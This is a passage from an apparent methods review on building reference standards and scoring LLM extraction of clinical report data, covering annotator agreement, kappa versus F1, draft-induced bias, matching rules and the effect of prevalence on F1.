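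Pilot rounds show which rules annotators interpret differently. The annotators in *Text-mining clinically relevant cancer biomarkers for curation into the CIViC database* started with 100 sentences, discussed the difficulties by video and revised their manual. They then discarded those sentences because they had labelled them while still learning the task. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, agreement between two annotators, measured as F1, rose from 0.63 on the pilot documents to 0.72 on the test documents after the researchers refined the guidelines. Using broader categories on the same pilot documents raised agreement from 0.63 to 0.76. Asking for less detail can therefore improve agreement, but it is reasonable only if the people using the data don't need that detail.

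Next, two people annotate the same reports independently. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in unusual detail. The study tested an LLM system that searches years of hospital records to answer questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Four oncologists in Munich produced the reference. For each of 100 patients, two of them answered five questions without seeing each other's answers or any model output. They ignored documents from after a set date, preferred the most recent document when two conflicted, and could abstain if the record did not clearly support an answer.

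The two oncologists gave the same answer to 326 of the 500 questions, or 65.2%. A senior haematologist adjudicated the other 174, deciding the final answer after seeing both responses. This added 143 answers to the reference standard, which excludes the remaining 31 questions, nearly all because both oncologists had abstained.

The 65.2% figure understates how consistent the oncologists were. In about 56 of the 143 adjudicated cases, their answers meant the same thing in different words, and in five more they differed only in detail. Including those, they agreed on about 77% of the questions. Only 12 disagreements would have affected treatment. Dropping the 31 questions that the record could not answer made the test somewhat easier, since a system in daily use would still receive such questions. The adjudicator had also drafted the questions, and nobody reviewed the adjudicator's decisions.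 The CIViC project avoided relying on one person by having three annotators label each sentence and taking the majority answer.

Many studies have a second person annotate only a sample of the reports, as McPhaul and colleagues did with 33 of their pancreatic reports. This is enough for a rough estimate of agreement, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the reports that only one person read.

The last step is to lock the reference before anyone scores the model. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) instead revised theirs while developing the prompt for 289 liver tumour reports. They used the first annotations to guide the prompt, which exposed gaps in the annotations, and then updated the annotations. This is a good way to improve guidelines on development reports, but on test reports it tends to move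 the reference towards the model, because researchers recheck the answers on which the two disagree and not the mistakes they share. The best model scored 0.95 on the liver reports, the highest of the study's six projects, and the revisions may have contributed. Researchers who find errors after locking can publish the original score first, with the corrected one beside it. They should also recheck a random sample of the answers on which the model and reference agreed.

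### Measuring agreement between annotators

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two annotators agree. It can be misleading when a finding is uncommon. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 reports, each marks 50 as positive, and 30 of those are the same reports. Their raw agreement is 96%, yet they agree on only 30 of the 70 reports that at least one of them marked positive.

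| | Annotator B: positive | Annotator B: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: positive | 30 | 20 |
| Annotator A: negative | 20 | 930 |

They agree on 960 reports, or 96%, although each confirmed only 30 of the other's 50 positives. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If both annotators marked 5% of reports at random, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

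F1 can also measure agreement between two annotators, with one treated as the reference and the other as the model. In the example there are 30 true positives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, so F1 is 60 / 100 = 0.60. *RLIMS-P*, a paper on a text-mining tool for biology, points out that swapping the annotators only exchanges precision and recall, so F1 stays the same.

Kappa requires a count of true negatives, which span marking does not provide. Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005) showed that this matters little when negatives are plentiful, because kappa then approaches F1. If *a* is the number of shared positives, *b* and *c* are the two kinds of disagreement and *d* is the number of shared negatives, then

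κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / ((*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*))

When *d* is very large, the terms without *d* hardly matter, and the formula reduces to 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is F1. In the table, each annotator's 50 positives stay the same and only the number of reports changes.

| Reports | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.58 | 0.60 |
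| 10,000 | 99.6% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, if nearly all answers fall into one category. In *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*, two experts judged whether 51 statements that LLMs had extracted from research papers were correct. At first they agreed on 55%, with a kappa of 0.05. They then scored the same statements again using written rules and agreed on 92%, but kappa was still only 0.29. The paper attributes this to imbalance, since 48 of the 51 statements were correct. Imbalance does lower kappa, but the experts also agreed poorly on which statements were errors. The published figures imply that each expert called three statements wrong and that they agreed on only one of those.

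Studies often do not report how well their annotators agreed. Yang and colleagues assessed the risk of bias in 28 studies of radiology reports and rated the reference standard as unclear in 20 of them for this reason. They rated another two as high risk because the studies had not clearly defined the reference. Removing those two left the pooled sensitivity at 91% and the specificity at 96%. This is only mildly reassuring, because the 20 unclear studies remained in the calculation. Their references may have been good, but a reader cannot tell how much of the reported error came from the models and how much from the annotators.

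### Showing annotators the model's answer first

Annotation goes faster when people correct a model's draft instead of starting with an empty form, but this also tends to raise the model's score. Suppose a model gets 90% of answers right and reviewers accept half of its errors. The accepted errors become part of the reference, so the model scores 95%. In general, a model with accuracy *a* scores *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*, where *s* is the share of its errors that reviewers accept.

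High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule out this inflation in the model's score. If two people independently review the same draft, which is 90% correct, and each accepts half of its errors but makes no other mistakes, they agree on 95% of the answers, including 2.5% where both accepted the same error. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements can't correct that 2.5%, so the model scores 92.5%. With one reviewer it would score 95%, so adding a second halves the inflation.

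When a single reviewer creates the reference by checking one model's answers, the reference distorts comparisons with other models even more than it distorts that model's own score. Suppose two models are each 90% accurate but make their errors on different answers, and the reviewer accepts the first model's errors on 5% of answers. The first model then scores 95% against the reference, while the second scores 85% because its correct answers on that 5% are counted as errors. The models appear to be 10 points apart even though they are equally accurate.

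Evidence from medical images suggests that drafts make annotators' work more alike. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, three annotators corrected AI-drawn outlines of lesions in 16 images of the eye. They agreed considerably more than annotators who had drawn the outlines by hand, and 90% of the lesions in the final versions came from the drafts. One annotator added 20 haemorrhages, while the other two added one between them. The paper attributes the agreement to the quality of the drafts and notes that the first annotator generally marked more haemorrhages. But agreement would also have risen if the other two had overlooked lesions missing from the drafts.

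Chow and colleagues tested for this problem by having two pathologists annotate all 893 of their Taiwanese reports with the LLM's draft in view, and also annotate 196 of them without it. Kappa differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions, and the researchers concluded that the draft had not systematically influenced the pathologists. This is better evidence than most studies offer, but it is not conclusive. An average over many fields can hide a large effect in a few, and the pathologists may have remembered some of their answers because they annotated the same 196 reports both ways. Other studies have no such control, including the British one in which GPT-4o helped produce the reference for its own test.

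### How errors in the reference distort scores

Errors in the reference usually lower the score of a good model. On a yes/no field, suppose the model is right with probability *m* and the reference with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is *mr* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*). Against a reference that is wrong 5% of the time, a perfect model would score 95%, and a model that is 98% right would score 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 93%.

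When a model and the reference standard make the same errors, the model's measured accuracy is too high. Suppose the reference is wrong on 5% of reports, and the model makes the same errors on those and is wrong on another 2%. The model is right on 93% of reports but scores 98%, because it disagrees with the reference on only 2%. Shared errors are common when the same wording misleads both people and software, as when a history section describes an earlier cancer.

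Even a small error rate in the reference standard can greatly lower a model's measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports describe a finding, and annotators mislabel 5% of the positive reports and 5% of the negative ones. The reference standard then lists 140 reports as positive, of which 95 are correct and 45 are wrong. A perfect model would flag the 95 but not the 45, so its measured sensitivity would be 95 / 140, or 68%. Annotators rarely make that many mistakes on plainly negative reports, so the real effect is usually smaller.

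Moll and colleagues looked for errors in their reference standard after scoring their system. In one run, the system matched the reference on 77.8% of the 469 questions, with partial credit for incomplete lists. The senior haematologist then examined all 115 answers that differed from the reference. The system was right and the reference wrong in 11 cases, and both answers were defensible in another 39. Counting those 50 answers as correct would raise the score to at least 86%. That score could be too high, because the haematologist did not recheck the answers on which the system and the reference agreed, and both could be wrong on some of them. For the same reason, the reference may contain more errors than the 11 found, which make up about 2% of its answers.

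It is often hard to tell whether the model or the human reviewer is wrong. Kang and colleagues' LLM found 41 deaths among its 1,734 patients, whereas the surgeons' manual review found 11 among 1,366. At the LLM's rate, the manual group would have had about 32. The researchers suggest that surgeons reviewing many charts may have missed deaths recorded in less obvious places. But they did not verify the extra deaths, and they say further research is needed to determine whether these are real or extraction errors.

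The study's design allows other explanations too. The two groups contained different patients, and the surgeons used the full hospital record while the LLM worked from data already extracted for a research database. Kang and colleagues checked 50 patients per group and found the manual data 100% accurate and the LLM's data 90.8% accurate. That check could not resolve the question, because at the death rate the LLM reported, a sample of 50 patients would contain about one death. They also calculated agreement between the groups and got almost zero for every measure, even age. This was inevitable, since agreement is only meaningful when both methods describe the same patients. Reading the 41 records by hand, or looking up both groups in a death register, would have answered the question much better.

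### Is a second annotator a fair target?

If experts disagree on 10% of answers, it seems unreasonable to demand that a model match one of them 99% of the time. Many researchers therefore ask whether the model agrees with the reference as well as a second annotator would. Spaanderman and colleagues made this comparison for 15 open-weight LLMs, which a hospital can download and run itself, using reports from the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. Four of their six projects had figures for agreement between annotators. On melanoma reports, the best model scored 0.81 and the annotators 0.76. On Czech sarcoma reports, it scored 0.76 and the annotators 0.78. The researchers concluded that the models performed comparably to experts.

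The averages hide large differences between fields:

| Field | Best LLM against the reference | Annotators against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma: depth of the tumour | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Melanoma: metastasis in the sentinel node | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Melanoma: more than one primary tumour | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Melanoma: revised report | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Sarcoma: vascular invasion | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Sarcoma: necrosis | 0.62 | 0.88 |

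Necrosis affects the grade of a sarcoma, so a hospital could not ignore the last row just because the average looked good. Spaanderman and colleagues acknowledge that the human figures are also imprecise, because they often come from a few annotators and a small subset of reports. The interval for sentinel node metastasis runs from 0.46 to 0.72. The LLM figures are probably somewhat high, since each is the best of 90 combinations of model and prompting method.

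A bigger problem is that the two columns measure different things. The model's score measures its agreement with the consensus that annotators reached after resolving their differences. The human score measures how well individual annotators agreed with each other before resolving them. Suppose two annotators are each 95% right on a yes/no field and make independent errors. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of reports. If the consensus is perfect, a model that is 90.5% right also scores 90.5%, so it appears to equal the annotators but makes nearly twice as many errors as either one.

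The myeloma study has the same asymmetry, which Moll and colleagues acknowledge may favour their system. The system was wrong on 57 of 469 questions (12.2%), and the experts disagreed on 64 (13.6%). But usually only one of the two experts is wrong when they disagree, so they made about 64 errors in 938 answers, or 6.8% per expert, not counting questions both got wrong. The contrast is greater for errors that could affect treatment. The system made 33 of these (7.0%), while the experts had 12 such disagreements, or about 1.3% per expert.

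Researchers can test a model more fairly by comparing how often it agrees with each annotator with how often the annotators agree with each other, using the same reports and the same metric. The VALID framework uses duplicate human abstraction for this kind of comparison. Researchers can also score both the model and one annotator against a reference made by other people.

Agreement between annotators can be too low a standard for a model, even when the comparison is fair. In the English soft-tissue tumour reports, annotators scored only 0.38 against each other on why the clinician had requested the pathology examination. The best LLM scored higher, at 0.58, but that is still of little use to a researcher who needs that field. A model also tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same wording occurs, whereas several annotators make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large dataset.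 Matching a second annotator is therefore a reasonable target for well-defined fields on which people agree closely. For other fields, researchers should first improve the definition or accept that the reports don't contain a reliable answer.

### Agreement between models

Running two models and accepting the answers they agree on costs far less than hiring annotators, but it works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared two small language models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, on nine fields in each of 400 kidney biopsy reports. They report that both models gave the right answer for 64.0% of the 3,600 fields and the same wrong answer for 14.0%.

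The 14.0% is probably too high, because a third language model judged whether longer text answers matched, and its judgments were inconsistent. By its count, both models were wrong on 22.2% of answers, which is impossible because neither was wrong on more than about 17% in the main results. Yes/no fields avoid this problem because the researchers compared those answers exactly. Gemma correctly extracted whether a report described abnormal glomeruli, the filtering units of the kidney, in 299 reports, and Llama did so in 291. Both were right in 240 reports and both were wrong in 50, so about one in six of the 290 answers they agreed on was wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 28 reports.

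The same caution applies when one extraction is used to check another. Ge and Qiu (2026), in *One state, many questions*, used an LLM to extract eight fields from 8,138 TCGA pathology reports, then used the results to train and test a model that analyzes microscope slides. They checked the labels against an independent extraction, and kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. These values show that the labels are fairly reproducible, but the labels could still be wrong where both extractions made the same mistake.

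Agreement among LLM judges does not show that their scores are correct, because they can all miss the same errors. In *Using Consensus-Based Reasoning and Large Language Models to Extract Structured Data*, Bui, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs grade the output of other LLMs on more than 6,100 TCGA reports. The graders' scores correlated at 0.93 or higher. To check for shared errors, the researchers asked pathologists to review 138 randomly selected reports. Agreement with the pathologists was 99% for histology and 96% for grade, but only 89% for stage and 88% for laterality.

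## Deciding when an extracted value counts as correct

Once researchers have finalized the reference standard, they need a rule for deciding whether the model's answers match it. If a model returns "LVI" where the annotator wrote "lymphovascular invasion", the answer is correct, but an exact string comparison will count it as an error. The choice of rule can change F1 by several points, and occasionally by more than 20, for the same model output.

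### Six answers under three rules

The table below shows how six invented answers score under different matching rules. Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is the same string as the reference. Shared-word matching accepts any answer that shares at least one word with the reference. Matching by meaning accepts an answer if a clinician would take the same fact from it as from the reference.

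| Reference | Model | Exact | Shared word | Same meaning | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 cm | 2.3 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| invasive ductal carcinoma | invasive ductal carcinoma, grade 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.75 |
| lymphovascular invasion | LVI | No | No | Yes | 0.00 |
| positive, diffusely | diffuse positive | No | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| no residual carcinoma | residual carcinoma | No | Yes | No | 0.80 |
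| HER2 2+ | HER2 positive | No | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| **Accepted, or mean** | | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.59 |

Exact matching rejects three useful answers. Shared-word matching accepts five answers, but two are clinically wrong. An oncologist reading "residual carcinoma" would think that treatment had left tumour behind, when the pathologist found none. The other wrong answer concerns HER2, a protein that some breast cancers overproduce. A staining score of 2+ is equivocal, so the laboratory has to run a second test before anyone can call the tumour positive.

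The last column gives partial credit for shared words. Words in both answers are true positives, words only in the model's answer are false positives, and words only in the reference are false negatives. "Residual carcinoma" shares two words with its reference and lacks one, so its F1 is 4/5, or 0.80. This is the highest score among the five inexact answers, even though it reverses the finding. The mean of 0.59 is fairly close to the 0.67 from matching by meaning, so a reader could not detect the problem from the averages alone.

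Which rule is right depends on what happens to the answers next.

| Rule | An answer is correct if | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Strict span | The marked text has the same start, end and type as the reference | Software that uses the exact text, such as a tool that deletes names |
| Overlapping span | The marked text has the right type and overlaps the reference | Finding passages for a person to read |
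| Exact string | The value has the same characters, usually ignoring case and spaces | Fixed lists, such as grade or laterality |
| Synonymous value | The words differ but the meaning is the same | Short free text, such as histology |
| Normalised code | Both values convert to the same code | Registry fields and data from several hospitals |
| Tolerance | The number or date is within a set distance of the reference | Uses that a small error would not affect |
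| Judgement | A person or an LLM decides that the answers agree | Long answers, such as the reason for a test |

### From gene names to clinical notes

Biomedical entity recognition, in which programs mark the names of genes, proteins and cells in research abstracts, has long used both strict and lenient span matching. Two competitions in 2004 treated boundaries differently. JNLPBA had one correct answer for each name, while BioCreAtIvE listed acceptable alternatives, so a system could mark either "LH" or "serum LH". In *Various criteria in the evaluation of biomedical named entity recognition*, Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2006) compared the three systems that entered both. Each system's F1 was 3 to 8 points lower in JNLPBA, even after the researchers merged some of its categories to make the tasks more alike. The two competitions used different texts, so the matching rule was probably not the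 only cause.

The best JNLPBA system had an F1 of 72.6% when both boundaries had to match and 80.0% when either one was enough. Looser rules added little, with F1 at 80.8% if one string had to contain the other and 81.2% if any part overlapped. Ignoring the type of entity as well raised it to 87.7%.

Some of the errors under strict matching came from inconsistent annotation. Annotators had included the word "human" in the name that followed it in 110 of 1,790 cases in the training data, but in 129 of 130 cases in the test data. A system that learned the training convention would lose points on the test data, and F1 would count each misplaced boundary twice, as a false positive and a false negative, as it does a wrong grade.

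The i2b2 shared tasks and their successor, n2c2, brought this kind of evaluation to clinical text. In a shared task, many research teams run their systems on the same de-identified notes. Eight of the ten tasks between 2006 and 2019 concerned information extraction, according to *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024). Researchers still use the notes from these tasks and often report both strict and lenient scores.

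### How much the rule changes the score

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several LLaMA models and a BERT-type model to mark medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, then tested them on held-out i2b2 notes. Under strict matching, the largest LLaMA-3 model had an F1 of 0.872 and BERT 0.798, a lead of 7.4 points. Under lenient matching, the scores were 0.932 and 0.896, a lead of 3.6 points. About half of the LLM's advantage therefore came from placing boundaries where the annotators did, which hardly matters to a registrar who only needs the fact. The matching rule barely changed the LLM's lead in linking problems and drugs to their details, which was 4.1 points under strict matching and 4.3 under lenient.

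Hu and colleagues report from their error analysis that BERT made fewer boundary errors than the LLMs. But in their results, lenient matching raised BERT's scores more than those of the largest LLaMA-3 model on all four test sets, which suggests otherwise.

The gap between strict and lenient scores also depends on what the model extracts. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* describes a BERT-type model for primary care notes whose F1 was 0.524 under strict matching and 0.758 under lenient matching. The gap was 15 points for drugs (0.734 strict, 0.886 lenient) and 29 points for symptoms (0.380 strict, 0.672 lenient). Drug names usually have obvious boundaries, but annotators can reasonably disagree about whether a symptom includes "mild" or "in the left leg". Many findings in radiology reports are also descriptive phrases, so they probably have similarly large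 gaps.

Models with less training data also tend to lose more under strict matching. In *An in-depth evaluation of federated learning on biomedical natural language processing*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained BERT to find gene names, once on all their data and once on the share a single site would hold. Strict matching lowered the score by 4.4 points with all the data and by 12.9 points with one site's share.

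| Text | Model | Strict F1 | Lenient F1 | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names in abstracts | BERT | 0.973 | 0.989 | 1.6 | Peng and colleagues |
| n2c2 clinical notes | BERT | 0.822 | 0.879 | 5.7 | Peng and colleagues |
| i2b2 clinical notes | LLaMA-3-70B | 0.872 | 0.932 | 6.0 | Hu and colleagues |
| i2b2 clinical notes | BERT | 0.798 | 0.896 | 9.8 | Hu and colleagues |
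| Primary care notes | BlueBERT | 0.524 | 0.758 | 23.4 | *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* |

A strict and a lenient score in the same abstract may describe different outputs. *Automated Extraction of Key Entities from Non-English Mammography Reports* (Akcali, Cubuk and colleagues, 2025) gives a macro-averaged F1 of 0.99 for relaxed matching and 0.84 for exact matching. The 0.99 is for Gemini 1.5 Pro on 85 Turkish reports, and specialists created the reference by correcting Gemini's answers. The 0.84 is for a second, BERT-type model, which was trained on Gemini's answers and tested on 75 other reports that people had annotated. Because the model, reports and reference changed along with the matching rule, the 15-point difference does not show how well Gemini placed boundaries.

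Papers also define "relaxed" matching differently. In *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents*, the loose rule requires overlapping text and the right type. *Clinical entity-aware domain adaptation in low resource setting for inflammatory bowel disease* requires only the right type, so "of warfarin" can count as a match for "warfarin". The relaxed score in *Decoding substance use disorder severity from clinical notes* is the word-overlap F1 from the six-answer example, which gives partial credit to each answer.

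### Comparing strings when there are no spans

Prompted LLMs often return a value without marking where it came from, so researchers have to compare its text with the reference answer. *CORAL* (Sushil, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) showed early on how much the results depend on the scoring method. The researchers asked GPT-4 to extract symptoms, tests, tumour characteristics and treatments from 40 oncology notes on breast and pancreatic cancer. The mean F1 under exact matching was 0.51. BLEU, which measures how many of the word sequences in the model's answer also occur in the reference, averaged 0.73. ROUGE, which measures how many of the reference's words occur in the model's answer, averaged 0.72. An oncologist who reviewed the output for 20 of the notes judged 68% of it correct.

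Some exact-match errors were only differences in notation, such as "ER positive: 2020" for "ER+: 2020" (ER is the oestrogen receptor). Short answers were affected least. For tumour grade with its date, exact F1 was 0.91 and BLEU was 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.58 for procedures.

The oncologist's figure covers only half the notes and does not count facts that GPT-4 left out, so it is not a true value that the other three approximate. Expert review also needs a rule for scoring partly correct answers. The oncologist found 25% of the histology answers fully correct and another 59% partly correct, so a paper could report either 25% or 84%. The review took nearly 90 hours, or about four and a half hours per note.

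Cosine similarity is another way to give partial credit. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, lists of numbers that represent the words or meaning of each answer. With simple word counts as the vectors, "no residual carcinoma" and "residual carcinoma" have a similarity of 2/√6, or 0.82. Vectors from a language model capture more of the meaning, but a statement and its negation can still have a high similarity.

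In their study of 15 LLMs, Spaanderman and colleagues scored free text by cosine similarity, numbers by accuracy, and fields with fixed options by balanced accuracy, which averages the sensitivity for each category. They then averaged all the fields into one score. Each measure is reasonable for its type of field, but a cosine similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of answers are right, so the overall score of 0.76 for sarcoma reports does not mean that 76% of values were correct.

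Fuzzy matching counts an extracted value as correct if it is similar enough to the reference value. Yin, Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking commercial large language models for gene–disease–phenotype extraction*, set the cut-off at a similarity of 0.85 when they compared LLM output with a database of heart-defect genes. This cut-off tolerates spelling variants in long disease names but would be risky in a pathology report. One common measure of similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer string. "Grade 1" and "grade 2" differ in one of seven characters, so their similarity is 0.86 and they would match. "No residual carcinoma" and "residual carcinoma" differ by 3 of 21 characters and would also match, although they have opposite meanings. "LVI" would not match "lymphovascular invasion", although they mean the same thing.

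Yin and colleagues also counted a list as correct if any item agreed. Under that rule, a model can add wrong items without lowering its score, and they found that some models listed very common heart defects too often. Scoring each item is better for a list of biomarkers or lymph node groups.

### Synonym lists and coding systems

Normalisation converts both answers to a standard form before the comparison. The simplest kind removes differences in case, spacing and punctuation. A synonym list allows "LVI" and "lymphovascular invasion" to count as the same value.

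Researchers can take synonyms from existing vocabularies. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, combines many medical vocabularies and gives all the names of one concept the same identifier. SNOMED CT, a terminology for health records, also arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so software can tell that ductal carcinoma is a kind of carcinoma. Cancer registries use ICD-O-3, the third edition of the International Classification of Diseases for Oncology, which has one code for a tumour's site and another for its histology and behaviour. Invasive ductal carcinoma is coded 8500/3, where the 3 means malignant, and ductal carcinoma in situ is coded 8500/2.

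Synonyms help only a little when answers are long. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* tested the scoring method on reworded copies of the reference answers, which should all have been correct. Their mean word-overlap F1 was only 0.47. Adding SNOMED CT synonyms raised it to 0.49, and the best combination, a dictionary written by GPT plus reducing words to their base forms, raised it to 0.53. A model that was always right would therefore score only about 0.5 if it worded its answers differently from the reference answers. In a short field such as histology, a single synonym can decide the whole match, so a good synonym list should help much more.

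Mapping adds errors of its own. A list that expands "PNI" to "perineural invasion" will be wrong if the doctor meant the prognostic nutritional index. Software that searches for concepts without checking for negation can code "no lymphovascular invasion" as lymphovascular invasion. A code that is too broad can also hide a model's mistakes. If the software maps both ductal and lobular carcinoma to "breast carcinoma", a model that confuses them will still be scored as correct.

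Narrow codes, by contrast, can leave a mismatch in place. Converting to ICD-O-3 would not have resolved Győrffy's mismatch between "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" and plain "adenocarcinoma", because the two terms have different codes (8500/3 and 8140/3). The researcher would also need a rule that accepts a more specific term only if the report supports the extra detail.

If a model extracts the right text for 95% of fields and the software maps 97% of those to the right code, about 92% of fields are both extracted and coded correctly. A registry needs this combined figure, but developers need the separate figures to know which step to fix. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* scores term recognition alone and then combined with linking to SNOMED CT.

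### Numbers and dates

Software should convert units before it compares measurements, so that "2.3 cm" and "23 mm" match. How much error to allow depends on the use. In lung cancer, a tumour of 2.0 cm is T1b and one of 2.1 cm is T1c, so a tolerance of 1 mm could count a value as correct even though it gives the wrong stage. The same error would matter little in a study of average tumour size. The right tolerance for dates, such as the 30 days allowed in the North Carolina registry study, also depends on the use.

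Grouping numbers into categories also creates an uneven tolerance for error. Mallick and Roy had to group numbers because decision models can only choose from a list of options. Their categories for tumour size were up to 20 mm, over 20 to 40 mm, and over 40 mm. With these categories, reading 21 mm as 39 mm counts as correct, but reading 20 mm as 21 mm counts as wrong.

Categories can also make a field too easy. For the number of lymph nodes examined, the main cut-off was 18, and 1,073 of the 1,113 reports had 18 or more. A program that always answered "18 or more" would be 96% accurate. The best model in the study chose the right category for 98.5% of numbers overall, but that figure does not measure how often it extracted the exact number. Anyone who wants to store the actual measurements would have to score the exact values.

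### LLMs as matchers

Expert review is slow, so researchers increasingly use an LLM to decide whether two answers agree. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for radiology. It is designed to compare AI-drafted reports with radiologists' reports, not to check extracted fields, but the matching problem is the same.

RadMatch first splits each report into single findings. An LLM then pairs findings about the same organ and abnormality, even if they are worded differently. One finding can be paired with several others, as when one report mentions bilateral pleural effusions and the other describes the left and right sides separately. Fixed rules and an LLM then compare each pair on ten attributes, including side, size and whether the finding is present. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" form a pair because they concern the same abnormality,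 and the system records one error instead of counting both a missed finding and an invented one. Shared-word matching would accept this pair as correct.

The researchers compared RadMatch's error counts with those of radiologists on four sets of reports. On one set of chest X-ray reports, the rank correlation was 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. Three radiologists then reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 pairs of reports. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors, but kept only 75 of the 100 errors that RadMatch had rated clinically significant.

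The review of individual decisions is better evidence about the matching, because two error counts can agree even if they include different errors. But the radiologists saw each decision before judging it, which tends to raise agreement, and only one of them reviewed each pair of reports.

Corbière and colleagues also tried eight LLMs as the judge. Seven gave broadly similar results, but the smallest, with 4 billion parameters, did much worse. On most comparisons, a single prompt for the number of significant errors agreed with radiologists about as well as the three-stage system did. The main advantage of the three-stage system is that a person can check each match and see why it counted as an error.

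A hospital that uses an LLM to score extracted fields should have people check a random sample of its decisions, without seeing what the LLM decided. Two rates matter: *s*, the share of right answers that the matcher accepts, and *f*, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A model with true accuracy *a* will then have a measured accuracy of

*as* + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose a matcher accepts 98% of correct values (*s* = 0.98) and 20% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.20). A model that is 90% accurate scores 90.2%, so the matcher appears almost perfect. But a model that is 70% accurate scores 74.6%, which shrinks the difference between the two models from 20 points to less than 16. With good estimates of both rates, researchers can estimate the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). A good model produces few wrong answers, so the sample used to estimate the rates must be large enough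 to include a fair number of them. A separate set of difficult pairs, with negations, swapped sides and neighbouring grades, can show which mistakes the matcher tends to accept.

### What a paper must state

Readers can compare F1 scores from two papers only if both counted answers in the same way. A paper should therefore state:

- whether it scored every mention in the text or one value per field and report;
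- which boundaries and types had to match, or how the software cleaned up strings and units;
- which synonym list or coding system it used, in which version, and whether it applied this to the reference too;
- what tolerance it allowed for numbers and dates, and where it put values that fell exactly on a cut-off;
- how it scored blanks, partial answers, lists and wrong values;
- whether the average was macro, which gives every field or class equal weight, or micro, which pools all decisions;
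- who judged the answers, or which LLM and prompt did so, and how often that judge was wrong.

Mallick and Roy address most of the points that apply to their study. They counted a value as correct only if it matched exactly, ignoring case and spaces, and they put values that fell on a cut-off in the lower category. Some of their questions gave the decision models no blank option for "not stated", so they also scored the output with blanks merged into the nearest available answer. Mean accuracy changed by about 0.0002, so the handling of blanks had little effect on the results.

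A study that uses a lenient rule should also publish the strict score for the same output. *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, which tests extraction on documents that assess new medicines, reports textual accuracy and semantic accuracy separately. It also states that its semantic score accepts more than synonyms. When the LLM merged two related fields, the output counted as correct if one of them was right.

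## Reading F1 and sensitivity when a finding is rare

A model can have the same sensitivity and specificity at two hospitals but an F1 of 0.95 at one and 0.43 at the other, because F1 also depends on prevalence, the share of reports that contain the finding. Many findings that change a cancer patient's treatment are uncommon, so readers need to know the finding's prevalence in the test set to interpret the F1.

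### How prevalence changes F1

Let *p* be the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. As shares of all reports, true positives are *pSe*, false negatives are *p*(1 − *Se*) and false positives are (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*). Putting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

F1 = 2*pSe* / (2*pSe* + *p*(1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*))

which simplifies to

F1 = 2*pSe* / (*pSe* + *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*))

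*Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) derives an equivalent formula from the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, where PPV is *pSe* / (*pSe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)). The table applies both formulas to a model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 on 10,000 reports.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | PPV | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
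| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 1,900 | 400 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

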